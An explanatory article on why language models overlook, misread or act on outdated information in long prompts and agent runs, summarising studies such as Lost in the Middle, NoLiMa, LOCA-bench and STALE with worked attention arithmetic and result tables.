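# How Language Models Fail to Use the Information They Have, and What Helps

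## What does it mean for a model to have information and not use it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Chatbots run on language models, and so do agents, which let a model take actions over many steps, such as searching a calendar, sending an email, or editing a file. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have lacked the right information, or it may have had the information in the text it had just received and not used it. These two cases look the same from the outside, but they need different fixes. A model that lacks a fact has to get it from somewhere, but more facts may not help a model that overlooks the ones it has.

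### From text to answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens a model receives when it produces an answer make up its context, or prompt, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in. Besides the user's question, the context often holds the developer's instructions, earlier conversation and documents. Any text in the context that bears on the answer counts as evidence. The model also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that define it. For example, a model can name the capital of France without being given it in the prompt.

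A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so newer information has to reach it through the context. Retrieval means searching a store or the web for text to add to the context. An agent memory is a store outside the model that keeps information between steps or sessions. A note in that store can affect the answer only if it is put into the context.

Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that a stack of layers updates one after another. Attention is the operation by which the model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. From the hidden state of the current token $t$ it computes a query $q_t$, and from the hidden state of each token $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The softmax function then turns the match between the query and each key into a weight:

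$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $o_t$ is the mixture of values that goes into the hidden state of token $t$. The weights add up to one, so a relevant token can contribute almost nothing when the context contains many other tokens. Suppose the only relevant token has a score of 5 before the exponential and every other token has a score of 0. The relevant token gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens, but only about 1.5% among 10,000. This arithmetic does not predict a model's accuracy, because real models can learn far larger gaps between scores and each layer has many attention heads, which each do this computation with their own queries and keys.

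After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers can also examine a model partway through its computation. A layer readout applies the vocabulary matrix to the hidden state of a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would produce if it stopped there. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from hidden states, often by computing $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the hidden state $h$. A successful probe establishes that the information is in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Steering changes hidden states during a run to change the output, for instance by adding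 a vector to them. It comes closer to testing use because it intervenes in the computation.

### One fact on its way to an answer

In an invented example, an office assistant stores an invitation on Monday for a project meeting on Thursday at ten in Room A. On Tuesday the organiser writes that the meeting has moved to Room B. On Thursday morning an employee asks the assistant where to go.

For the reply to be right, the assistant has to store Tuesday's message, a search has to find it, and the software has to place it in the prompt. Attention then has to carry "Room B" to the point where the answer begins, the hidden states there have to represent Room B as the current location, and the model has to score Room B above Room A when it predicts the next token. Finally, the written reply has to give Room B as the location. Each of these steps can fail. If the memory condenses Tuesday's message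 to "some changes to logistics", the new room is lost at the first step. A search for "project meeting Thursday" may return only Monday's invitation, which shares more words with the query. The assistant may even work out in its notes that the room is B and then copy Room A into the reply from an old template.

Four kinds of failure are relevant here. Ignored information is correct, sufficient evidence in the context that does not affect the answer, as when Tuesday's message is in the prompt and the assistant still sends the employee to Room A. Stale information was true until something newer replaced it, like Monday's invitation after Tuesday's message. Information is incomplete when the context lacks something needed to answer the question. If the organiser had only written "we have to move, details to follow", no careful reader could name the new room, though an assistant might name one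 anyway. Untrusted information comes from a source that there is little reason to believe or that has no right to give instructions, such as a notice of the move from an unknown outside address that also asks for the list of attendees.

These kinds of failure overlap. When both of the organiser's messages are in the prompt and the assistant follows the older one, it acts on stale information and ignores the correction. The two messages also form a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between two pieces of evidence or between evidence and parametric knowledge. Fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, an assistant that always accepts the latest message will correctly answer Room B, but it will also accept what the stranger says.

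There are four kinds of remedy. Numerical confidence estimates indicate how likely an answer is to be right, so that a system can check again or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question. These estimates help only to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are actually right. Changes to attention raise or lower the weight that particular tokens receive. Other methods read or edit the model's internal representations, using probes and steering to find a fact in the hidden states and make the output reflect it. Memory systems sort information before the model reads it, for example by setting aside Monday's invitation when Tuesday's message arrives.

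### Telling "did not have it" from "had it and did not use it"

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before language models existed. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students, naming a category before each word or group of words ("weapons", then "bomb, cannon"). The students then wrote down the words they remembered, half of them with the category names in front of them and half without. On the list with 48 words in 48 categories, the students with these cues recalled about 20 more words on average, a gain of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words the students without cues failed to recall were available in memory but not accessible. Guessing from the category names could explain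 only a small part of the difference.

The experiment depended on keeping everything the same until the moment of recall. This is easy to do with a language model, because a researcher can keep the weights fixed and ask for the same information again with a different prompt.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts encoded in a model's parameters from facts the model can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in most of eight tries after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (reasoning before answering).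 Across the models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The passage may help a model guess a fact as well as recall it, which would inflate the encoded share, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

A first letter gives away much less of the answer than a passage does. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six models with downloadable weights to name words from their definitions. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. It gave the right word in all 20 samples when the prompt added that the word begins with "u", and in none of 20 without that hint. Across all the English words that the models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points compared with trying again, while a wrong letter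 lowered it. The experiment cannot show whether the letter helps the model retrieve a stored word or only narrows the search for one that fits.

To test whether a model uses evidence in its context, researchers compare several runs of the same question. A closed-book run supplies only the question and shows what the model can answer from parametric knowledge or by guessing. An evidence-only run adds just the passages needed, and a full-context run adds the whole context. If the office assistant answers Room B when given only Tuesday's message, but Room A when given the whole mailbox with that message in it, it had the information and did not use it. If it fails with Tuesday's message alone, the problem is in reading or reasoning. If it already answers correctly in the closed-book run, a correct answer with the mailbox doesn't show whether it used the mailbox.

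In June 2026 a study from the University of Western Ontario set up these runs on matched questions and added a run with retrieved passages. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured the share of the possible benefit that each condition recovers:

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

$S_c$ is the score in the condition of interest, $S_{\text{no}}$ is the closed-book score, and $S_{\text{oracle}}$ is the score when the model is given only the needed evidence. The formula accounts for the closed-book score because a score of 0.60 is a larger gain over 0.10 than over 0.50. The table gives the three main models' scores on 200 synthetic questions and on 200 from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require combining several passages. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the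 correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Questions | Closed-book | Full context | Retrieved passages | Needed evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B | Synthetic | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma3-12B | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
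| Gemma3-12B | HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

On the synthetic questions, the models could answer from the evidence alone, but they lost almost half of that ability when the same evidence was part of a long input. On HotpotQA, the models did better with the full context than with retrieved passages. The search picked three chunks of text by matching words and often left out a passage needed for the answer. A low score with retrieved passages can therefore mean that the model never received the evidence it needed.

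The synthetic result may have a similar flaw. In a follow-up with inputs of different lengths, the share that Qwen2.5-14B recovered from the full context was 1.00 at 4,000 tokens, 0.60 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.16 at 32,000. At the longest setting, it recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input, 0.43 when it was in the tenth before that, and almost nothing when it was anywhere else. Xia interprets this as a failure to use evidence, consistent with the accuracy loss other researchers have found in long prompts. But the share would also roughly halve with each doubling of length if only the last 5,000 tokens or so had reached the model. Xia configured a window of 32,768 tokens and kept the longest inputs out of the main comparison to avoid truncation, so this remains a suspicion. If it is correct, much of the "unused" evidence was never in the context, and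 the synthetic scores in the table overstate the problem.

The study is also limited to five models with 8 to 24 billion weights, well below the strongest systems. Its formula does not work when providing the needed evidence does not improve on the closed-book run, which happened in about a quarter of the HotpotQA question groups.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) makes a similar comparison using 1,540 questions about long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question once with five retrieved memories and once with none. Depending on how the system stored and searched its memories, retrieval failures affected 11–46% of the questions, while failures to use a relevant memory affected only 4–8%. The retrieval failures include cases where the system had already lost the detail when it wrote the memory. Five short entries are easy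 to read, so the 4–8% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would fail to use information in a crowded prompt.

### Agents that act without looking, or without looking back

An agent's context grows with each action it takes and each result it gets. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines the moments when an agent takes a "write" action, one that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. It calls the agent's grounding incomplete when the information the action requires has not yet entered the context, and overlooked when the action contradicts information already there. Suppose the office assistant is about to send everyone a reminder that says Room A. If it opened Tuesday's message ten steps earlier, the grounding is overlooked, because the assistant is ignoring information it has. If it never checked for changes, the grounding is incomplete.

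To see how common each type is, the researchers examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini from each of two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 20 failures were labeled overlooked and 8 incomplete. In AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps, 10 were labeled overlooked and 11 incomplete, and the other 9 had different causes, such as faulty logic. The samples are small, and a language model assigned the AppWorld labels. Still, half of the 60 failures were labeled overlooked, and more information alone would not have prevented those.

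The remedy, also called ACCORD, adds a second agent that reviews each write action before the main agent takes it. The second agent receives the proposed action and the history so far, retrieves relevant facts from earlier steps, and looks up missing ones without changing anything. It then approves the action, or rejects it and adds the conflicting evidence to the main agent's context. The main agent also has standing instructions to explore its surroundings first and to inspect content instead of guessing at it. On AppWorld's harder tasks, GPT-5-mini's completion rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 73.4% to 84.2%. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini went from 70.6% to 78.0%.

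Most of the gain on the harder AppWorld tasks came from the instructions, which alone brought GPT-5-mini to 60.4%. The second agent added only 2.2 points on these tasks, and 6 points on the normal ones, and required extra model calls for every write. The timing of the evidence also seems to matter. On the normal tasks, the instruction to explore first, when used by itself, lowered completion slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%, perhaps because the facts the agent found were far back in the context by the time it needed them. Having the agent criticise its own proposed actions without looking anything up lowered completion to 60.1%.

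Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tried to turn the distinction into a formal test for agent logs. Their tool, AgentScope, breaks a log into steps and collects the set $N_{\text{claim}}$ of steps $n_c$ at which the agent claims that information is missing. It then compares each claim with stretches of the earlier context, $W_1$ to $W_m$. The log contains a "context miss" if

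$$\exists\, n_c \in N_{\text{claim}}:\ \text{infoPresent}(\text{claim}_c, W_1,\dots,W_m)\ \lor\ \text{confidentUngrounded}(\text{output}_c, W_1,\dots,W_m)$$

AgentScope's test for unused information is met if, at some step, the supposedly missing information was in the context, or the agent reached a firm conclusion without citing support from the context. If the information was absent, the tool records "insufficient context" instead. A language model makes each of these judgements, so the test is only as reliable as that model. On 303 logs with planted failures of ten types, AgentScope named the right type in 42–46% of cases with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges. The same models named the right type in 18–21% of cases when they read the whole log at once.

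The formula is also narrower than Bi and colleagues' description of a context miss as any failure to use available context when the agent needed it. It covers only steps at which the agent says that something is missing, so it would not count an assistant's fully confident reply of "Room A".

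## When do models ignore information in a long prompt?

An office assistant with a whole mailbox in its prompt may overlook the message about Room B for four reasons. The message may be in an unfavourable position, such as the middle of the mailbox. The prompt may simply be long. Other messages may look similar, such as room changes for other meetings. Or the message may share few words with the question, for instance if the organiser wrote "we'll be next to the kitchen instead" without mentioning the meeting or a room. These causes tend to occur together in a real mailbox, because a longer mailbox has more messages in the middle and more notices about rooms. Researchers separate them by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

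### Position in the prompt

The position of information in the prompt was the first of the four factors to attract wide attention. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Accuracy was highest when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and lower when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate at the worst position than when it was given no passages.

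Two years later the effect had disappeared from at least one simple task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on finding one sentence in a long stretch of essays or research papers. It tried the sentence in 11 positions at each of eight lengths and found no notable difference between positions. Position still mattered when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the start.

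Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But it published its code, and other groups have found similar drops in performance as prompts get longer.

### How length dilutes attention

In May 2025, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind said such losses occur because long prompts dilute the model's attention, and he advised cutting irrelevant text, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*.

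For a single attention head, the softmax formula also gives the lead that a relevant token needs as the prompt grows. If its score is 5 higher than that of each of $n$ equal distractors, its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the weight is 0.13 with 1,000 distractors and 0.0015 with 100,000. To keep half of the weight with $n$ distractors, the token would need a lead of $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 distractors and 11.5 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in distractors raises the required lead by only 2.3.

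A real model can get that lead in several ways, or do without it. It may need only one head to find the token. An early layer can record in a token's hidden state that the message concerns Thursday's meeting, which helps a later layer match it more strongly. Training can sharpen attention by making queries and keys larger. If that doubles every score, the lead of 5 becomes 10, and the weight among 100,000 distractors rises from 0.0015 to 0.18. Even a small weight can be enough if the values of the irrelevant tokens are small or cancel each other out.

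The assumption that all distractors are equal makes the problem look easier than it is. In practice some score much higher than others, and a longer prompt gives more chances for one of them to match the evidence. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, worked this out for one head whose $N$ distractors have random, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They assumed that the evidence never scores above $\gamma$, and that accuracy is at most $a_0$ (the rate of lucky guesses, for example) when the evidence gets less than a share $\rho$ of the weight. Accuracy then has an upper limit:

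$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{N}, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, which sets how sharply attention concentrates on high scores, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The proof relies on the fact that a single distractor scoring $b$ or more is enough to push the evidence's share of attention down to $\rho$ or lower. The probability that none of the $N$ distractors scores that high is $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. If $b$ is four standard deviations above the average distractor score, that probability is 97% with 1,000 distractors and 4% with 100,000.

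For accuracy to stay high, the highest score the evidence can reach must grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens or passages that could plausibly compete with the evidence. $N$ may be far smaller than the number of tokens in the prompt. The required score grows slowly, from about $3.7\sigma$ at 1,000 distractors to $4.8\sigma$ at 100,000, but this is only a minimum, because many weak distractors can also collectively dilute the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues present the result as a stress test, not a prediction for any particular model.

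### Length with nothing to distract

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether removing whatever competes for a model's attention is enough to fix these failures. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between them. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models find it most easily. The problems came from school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). A fourth task was to add three variables from a list of 50.

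With essays added as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler. Its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. The model recited and answered in separate runs, so the results show that it could find the evidence, but not that it did so while answering.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, 25,000 spaces separated the question from the facts that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. The model repeated the facts and calculated that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it concluded that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2. When the researchers moved the evidence next to the question and put all the spaces before both, performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B.

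In the last version, they masked the filler so the models could not attend to it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

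Masked tokens have a weight of zero, so dilution cannot explain these losses. The only difference from the short prompt was the distance between evidence and question. Models encode position in their queries and keys, and Du and colleagues connect the losses to a bias in the positions that models are trained on. However, a 30,000-token gap in a prompt is also very unusual, which may itself lower accuracy. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with spaces. Distance cannot fully explain the losses either, because the models also lost accuracy when the evidence was right next to the question.

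Larger models did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly, and it lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The study also reports that Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but Claude's scores for adding variables match its HumanEval scores at every length. This looks like a copying error and casts doubt on the other Claude results. Length by itself therefore seems to have hurt mainly small models.

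### Similar-looking text

Text that resembles the evidence lowers accuracy more than neutral filler does, even for stronger models. In one of Chroma's tests, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the needle contained the advice to write every week. The distractors included the best tip from a college professor and the worst advice from the same classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the prompt got longer. With all four present, the GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were more likely to reply that the text contained no answer. Both replies ignore the needle, but a user can more easily notice the second.

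Ghaffari and colleagues kept the length fixed at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the kind of distractor. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, or covered the same subject but gave a different kind of information. When all the records followed the same template and differed only in the person or thing they described, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude, 96.7% for GPT-4.1 and roughly 85% for Gemma. Distractors that shared the right record's surname did less harm, with Claude at 100% and GPT-4.1 at 98.3%. This may be because records with the same surname still have different first names, which leaves more clues to tell them apart than a shared template does. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Gemma's figures are very uncertain because its server rejected 96% of the requests.

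In a smaller test, they hid a fact in a novel together with several decoy sentences that gave different values in the same wording. GPT-4o found the right value in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000 each. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values. This fits the idea of competition. But the formula predicts that accuracy keeps falling towards a floor, and ten trials per length are too few to distinguish that from a single early drop.

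These results are a problem for retrieval, because a search picks text that resembles the question. *UNREAL* (2026) compared the passages a search returns with randomly chosen ones, always keeping the passage with the answer in the prompt. It found that the retrieved distractors lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap widened with more text. An outdated value, such as Room A in Monday's invitation, is an especially close look-alike.

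The order of sentences in unrelated text can also matter. All 18 models Chroma tested did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences around the needle than when they left the essays in order. Chroma has no explanation for this result, which is surprising because one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay.

### Few words in common

Many tests of long prompts let the model find the evidence by matching words with the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that help. In one example, a sentence planted in the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The sentence and the question share no important words, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make the connection while searching the text.

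GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% in short prompts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the 13 models fell below half of their short-prompt scores at that length. GPT-4o's score fell much less on QA1, a more conventional test from the RULER benchmark in which the model answers a question from a set of documents. Du and colleagues measured 90.4% at 4,000 tokens and 88.2% at 128,000.

Small open models have the same pattern. The table shows results from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) for the models with no remedy applied.

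| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

Both models lost about a tenth of their QA1 score, but Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its NoLiMa score and Qwen3-4B almost nine-tenths.

NoLiMa does not isolate word overlap completely, because 72.4% of its question-and-needle pairs also require outside knowledge, like the location of the museum, according to Chroma. Chroma therefore wrote eight needles for each question that all answered it directly but varied in their similarity to it. It measured similarity with embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors that can be compared. In short prompts, the better models answered well even when the similarity was low. As the prompt grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles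 that were less similar to the question. The models could understand these needles, so the difficulty was finding them among the other sentences.

This fits how attention is calculated. Shared words can easily give a relevant token a much higher attention score than the distractors. Without them the gap is probably smaller, so fewer distractors are enough to outweigh the relevant token.

### Long conversations and agents

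Ordinary use combines all four causes. Chroma took 306 questions about long chat histories from the benchmark LongMemEval and asked each one twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did.

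An agent has to collect its evidence as well as read it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) simulates services such as email, calendars, online shops and the course platform Canvas. It kept the instructions for 15 office-type tasks the same but varied the amount of information in the services, so that the tool results an agent would need to read came to between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Each task had five versions, giving 75 runs at each length, and a run succeeded only if the final state of the services was right. The table gives the success rate in percent.

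| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

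When a run outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, so part of the decline came from missing information rather than ignored information. At the 128,000 setting, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens and DeepSeek's 191,000, well beyond their windows. Truncation is much less likely to explain the decline for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens and fit comfortably within their windows. Both models still lost about half or more of their success rate between the shortest setting and the 128,000 setting.

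Larger environments can also give the agent more work. In one task, the agent compiles a schedule of final exams from Canvas and email, and a larger environment can contain more courses to include. An agent that gets each entry right 99% of the time would complete a list of 10 without error about 90% of the time, but a list of 50 only 61% of the time. LOCA-bench therefore measures how agents cope with a growing workload as well as a growing context.

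Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and found four types of failure that were rare in small environments:

- Weaker reasoning across sources. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on Canvas but ignored the exams announced by email, and never looked up which course each exam belonged to.
- Forgotten instructions. An agent had to record results in an existing file without changing the column names. It did not open the file and made up its own names.
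- Too little exploration. An agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200 and stopped there.
- Altered facts. An agent correctly read that a machine had a vibration value of 1.61, then wrote 2.46 when it used the number later.

The altered vibration value is the clearest case of ignored information, since the right number was already in the context. The products that the shop agent missed were never in its context. The case of the column names involves both problems, because the agent ignored an instruction it had and so never obtained the names it needed. More generally, the number of tool calls stopped growing once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, so the agents examined a smaller share of larger environments.

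### What current models still get wrong

Simple retrieval has improved greatly since these studies. OpenAI's MRCR test places several similar requests in one long conversation, and the model has to find a particular one, such as the third. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the second version of this test with a million tokens, while earlier Claude models scored about 18.5%, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Scores 78.3% on MRCR v2*. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 100% on the eight-needle version between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. For the best models, neither length nor similar requests now prevent this kind of retrieval. However, MRCR's questions name the request to find, so the test doesn't measure how well models find information that shares few words with the question,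 which is what made NoLiMa hard.

Tasks that need many connected lookups still get harder with length. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links of a network whose nodes have meaningless names. In some questions, the model must name every node that links directly to a given node, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on these at a million tokens. In others, it must follow links outward from a starting node, so each step depends on the one before. On these, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Agentpedia reports these figures from a system card published in June by Anthropic (2026). Chroma has pointed out that a longer prompt also contains a larger network, which makes the problem itself harder, so the decline is not due to length alone.

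GPT-6 Astra, too, retrieves information almost perfectly but reasons over it less well. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Opper, which resells access to models, lists an independent score of 81% on long-context reasoning. This score alone can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions.

The evidence on agents is older, since LOCA-bench's scores are for models from late 2025. We can't tell from a test like MRCR whether newer models still fail in the same ways, because MRCR tells the model what to find and puts it in the prompt, whereas the agent compiling exam dates had to work out for itself that some of them were in the email.

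## When do models act on outdated information?

An outdated statement can look just like a current one. Suppose an organiser sends an invitation on Monday for a meeting in Room A, then changes the room. The invitation still concerns the right meeting, comes from the right person and was true when it was sent. A model needs other information in the context to know that the invitation is out of date.

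Information can become outdated through an explicit update, such as "the meeting has moved to Room B" or "I now prefer tea", or through an implied one. For example, if a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, an assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling. An explicit update requires the model to pick the newer of two statements, while an implied one also requires it to notice that the new fact affects the old one and work out how.

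### Many updates to one value

Models have trouble following explicit updates when there are many of them. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a test of proactive interference, the psychologists' term for older memories getting in the way of newer ones. Models read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", in which each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, in mixed order. They then had to give the last value in every category.

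Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates the largest still did fairly well, but all except one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the last update. With more updates they came from earlier in the stream, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared in it. Larger models were less likely to answer with old values, but context window size made no significant difference.

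More updates also make the prompt longer. To separate the effects of updates and length, Wang and Sun kept the stream of updates the same and changed only how many categories the models had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report 46. Prompt length and the number of old values were the same in both runs, so neither alone can explain the errors. An assistant that needs only one room number has a much easier task than one that must report many current values.

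Telling the models to disregard all earlier updates to a category hardly helped. It raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered on values given just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user starts a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 updates about as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without the exchange. But this makes the model discount everything before the exchange, including information that is still valid. The tests ended in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores at picking one of several similar requests from a long conversation suggest that newer models would do better.

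In a conversation, models can act on outdated information after a single update. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested dialogues with explicit changes of preference, and accuracy fell from 47.1% with one old value to 31.7% with six. With one old value, answers were right in 88 of 120 cases when that value appeared only far from the question, but in 25 of 120 when it came up again nearby. Some of these errors may be reasonable, because a late mention of the old value can look like a change of mind.

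Models also sometimes apply an update only in part. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) finds traces of the old interpretation in the final output even after short, recent and explicit corrections. An assistant corrected from Room A to Room B might name Room B but give directions to Room A. The proposed explanation is that a model commits to an interpretation early and, when corrected, patches its answer instead of working it out again. Explicitly rolling back the old interpretation reduced the traces.

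### Changes that nobody states

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios around implied updates. They define an implicit conflict by two conditions. First, the new message $m_n$, combined with general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, rules out the value $v_o$ that an earlier message gave for some attribute $a$ of the user:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

Second, no message after the earlier one says outright that the old value has lapsed.

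In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a broken leg stops a user from cycling. A language model wrote the message pairs, human experts reviewed and edited them, and the researchers placed each pair among up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chats.

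Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds. The second assumes that it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and the model has to object. The third, such as a request for this week's commute plan, mentions neither message but depends on the new one. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

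| System | Direct: same attribute | Direct: knock-on | False premise: same attribute | False premise: knock-on | Planning: same attribute | Planning: knock-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
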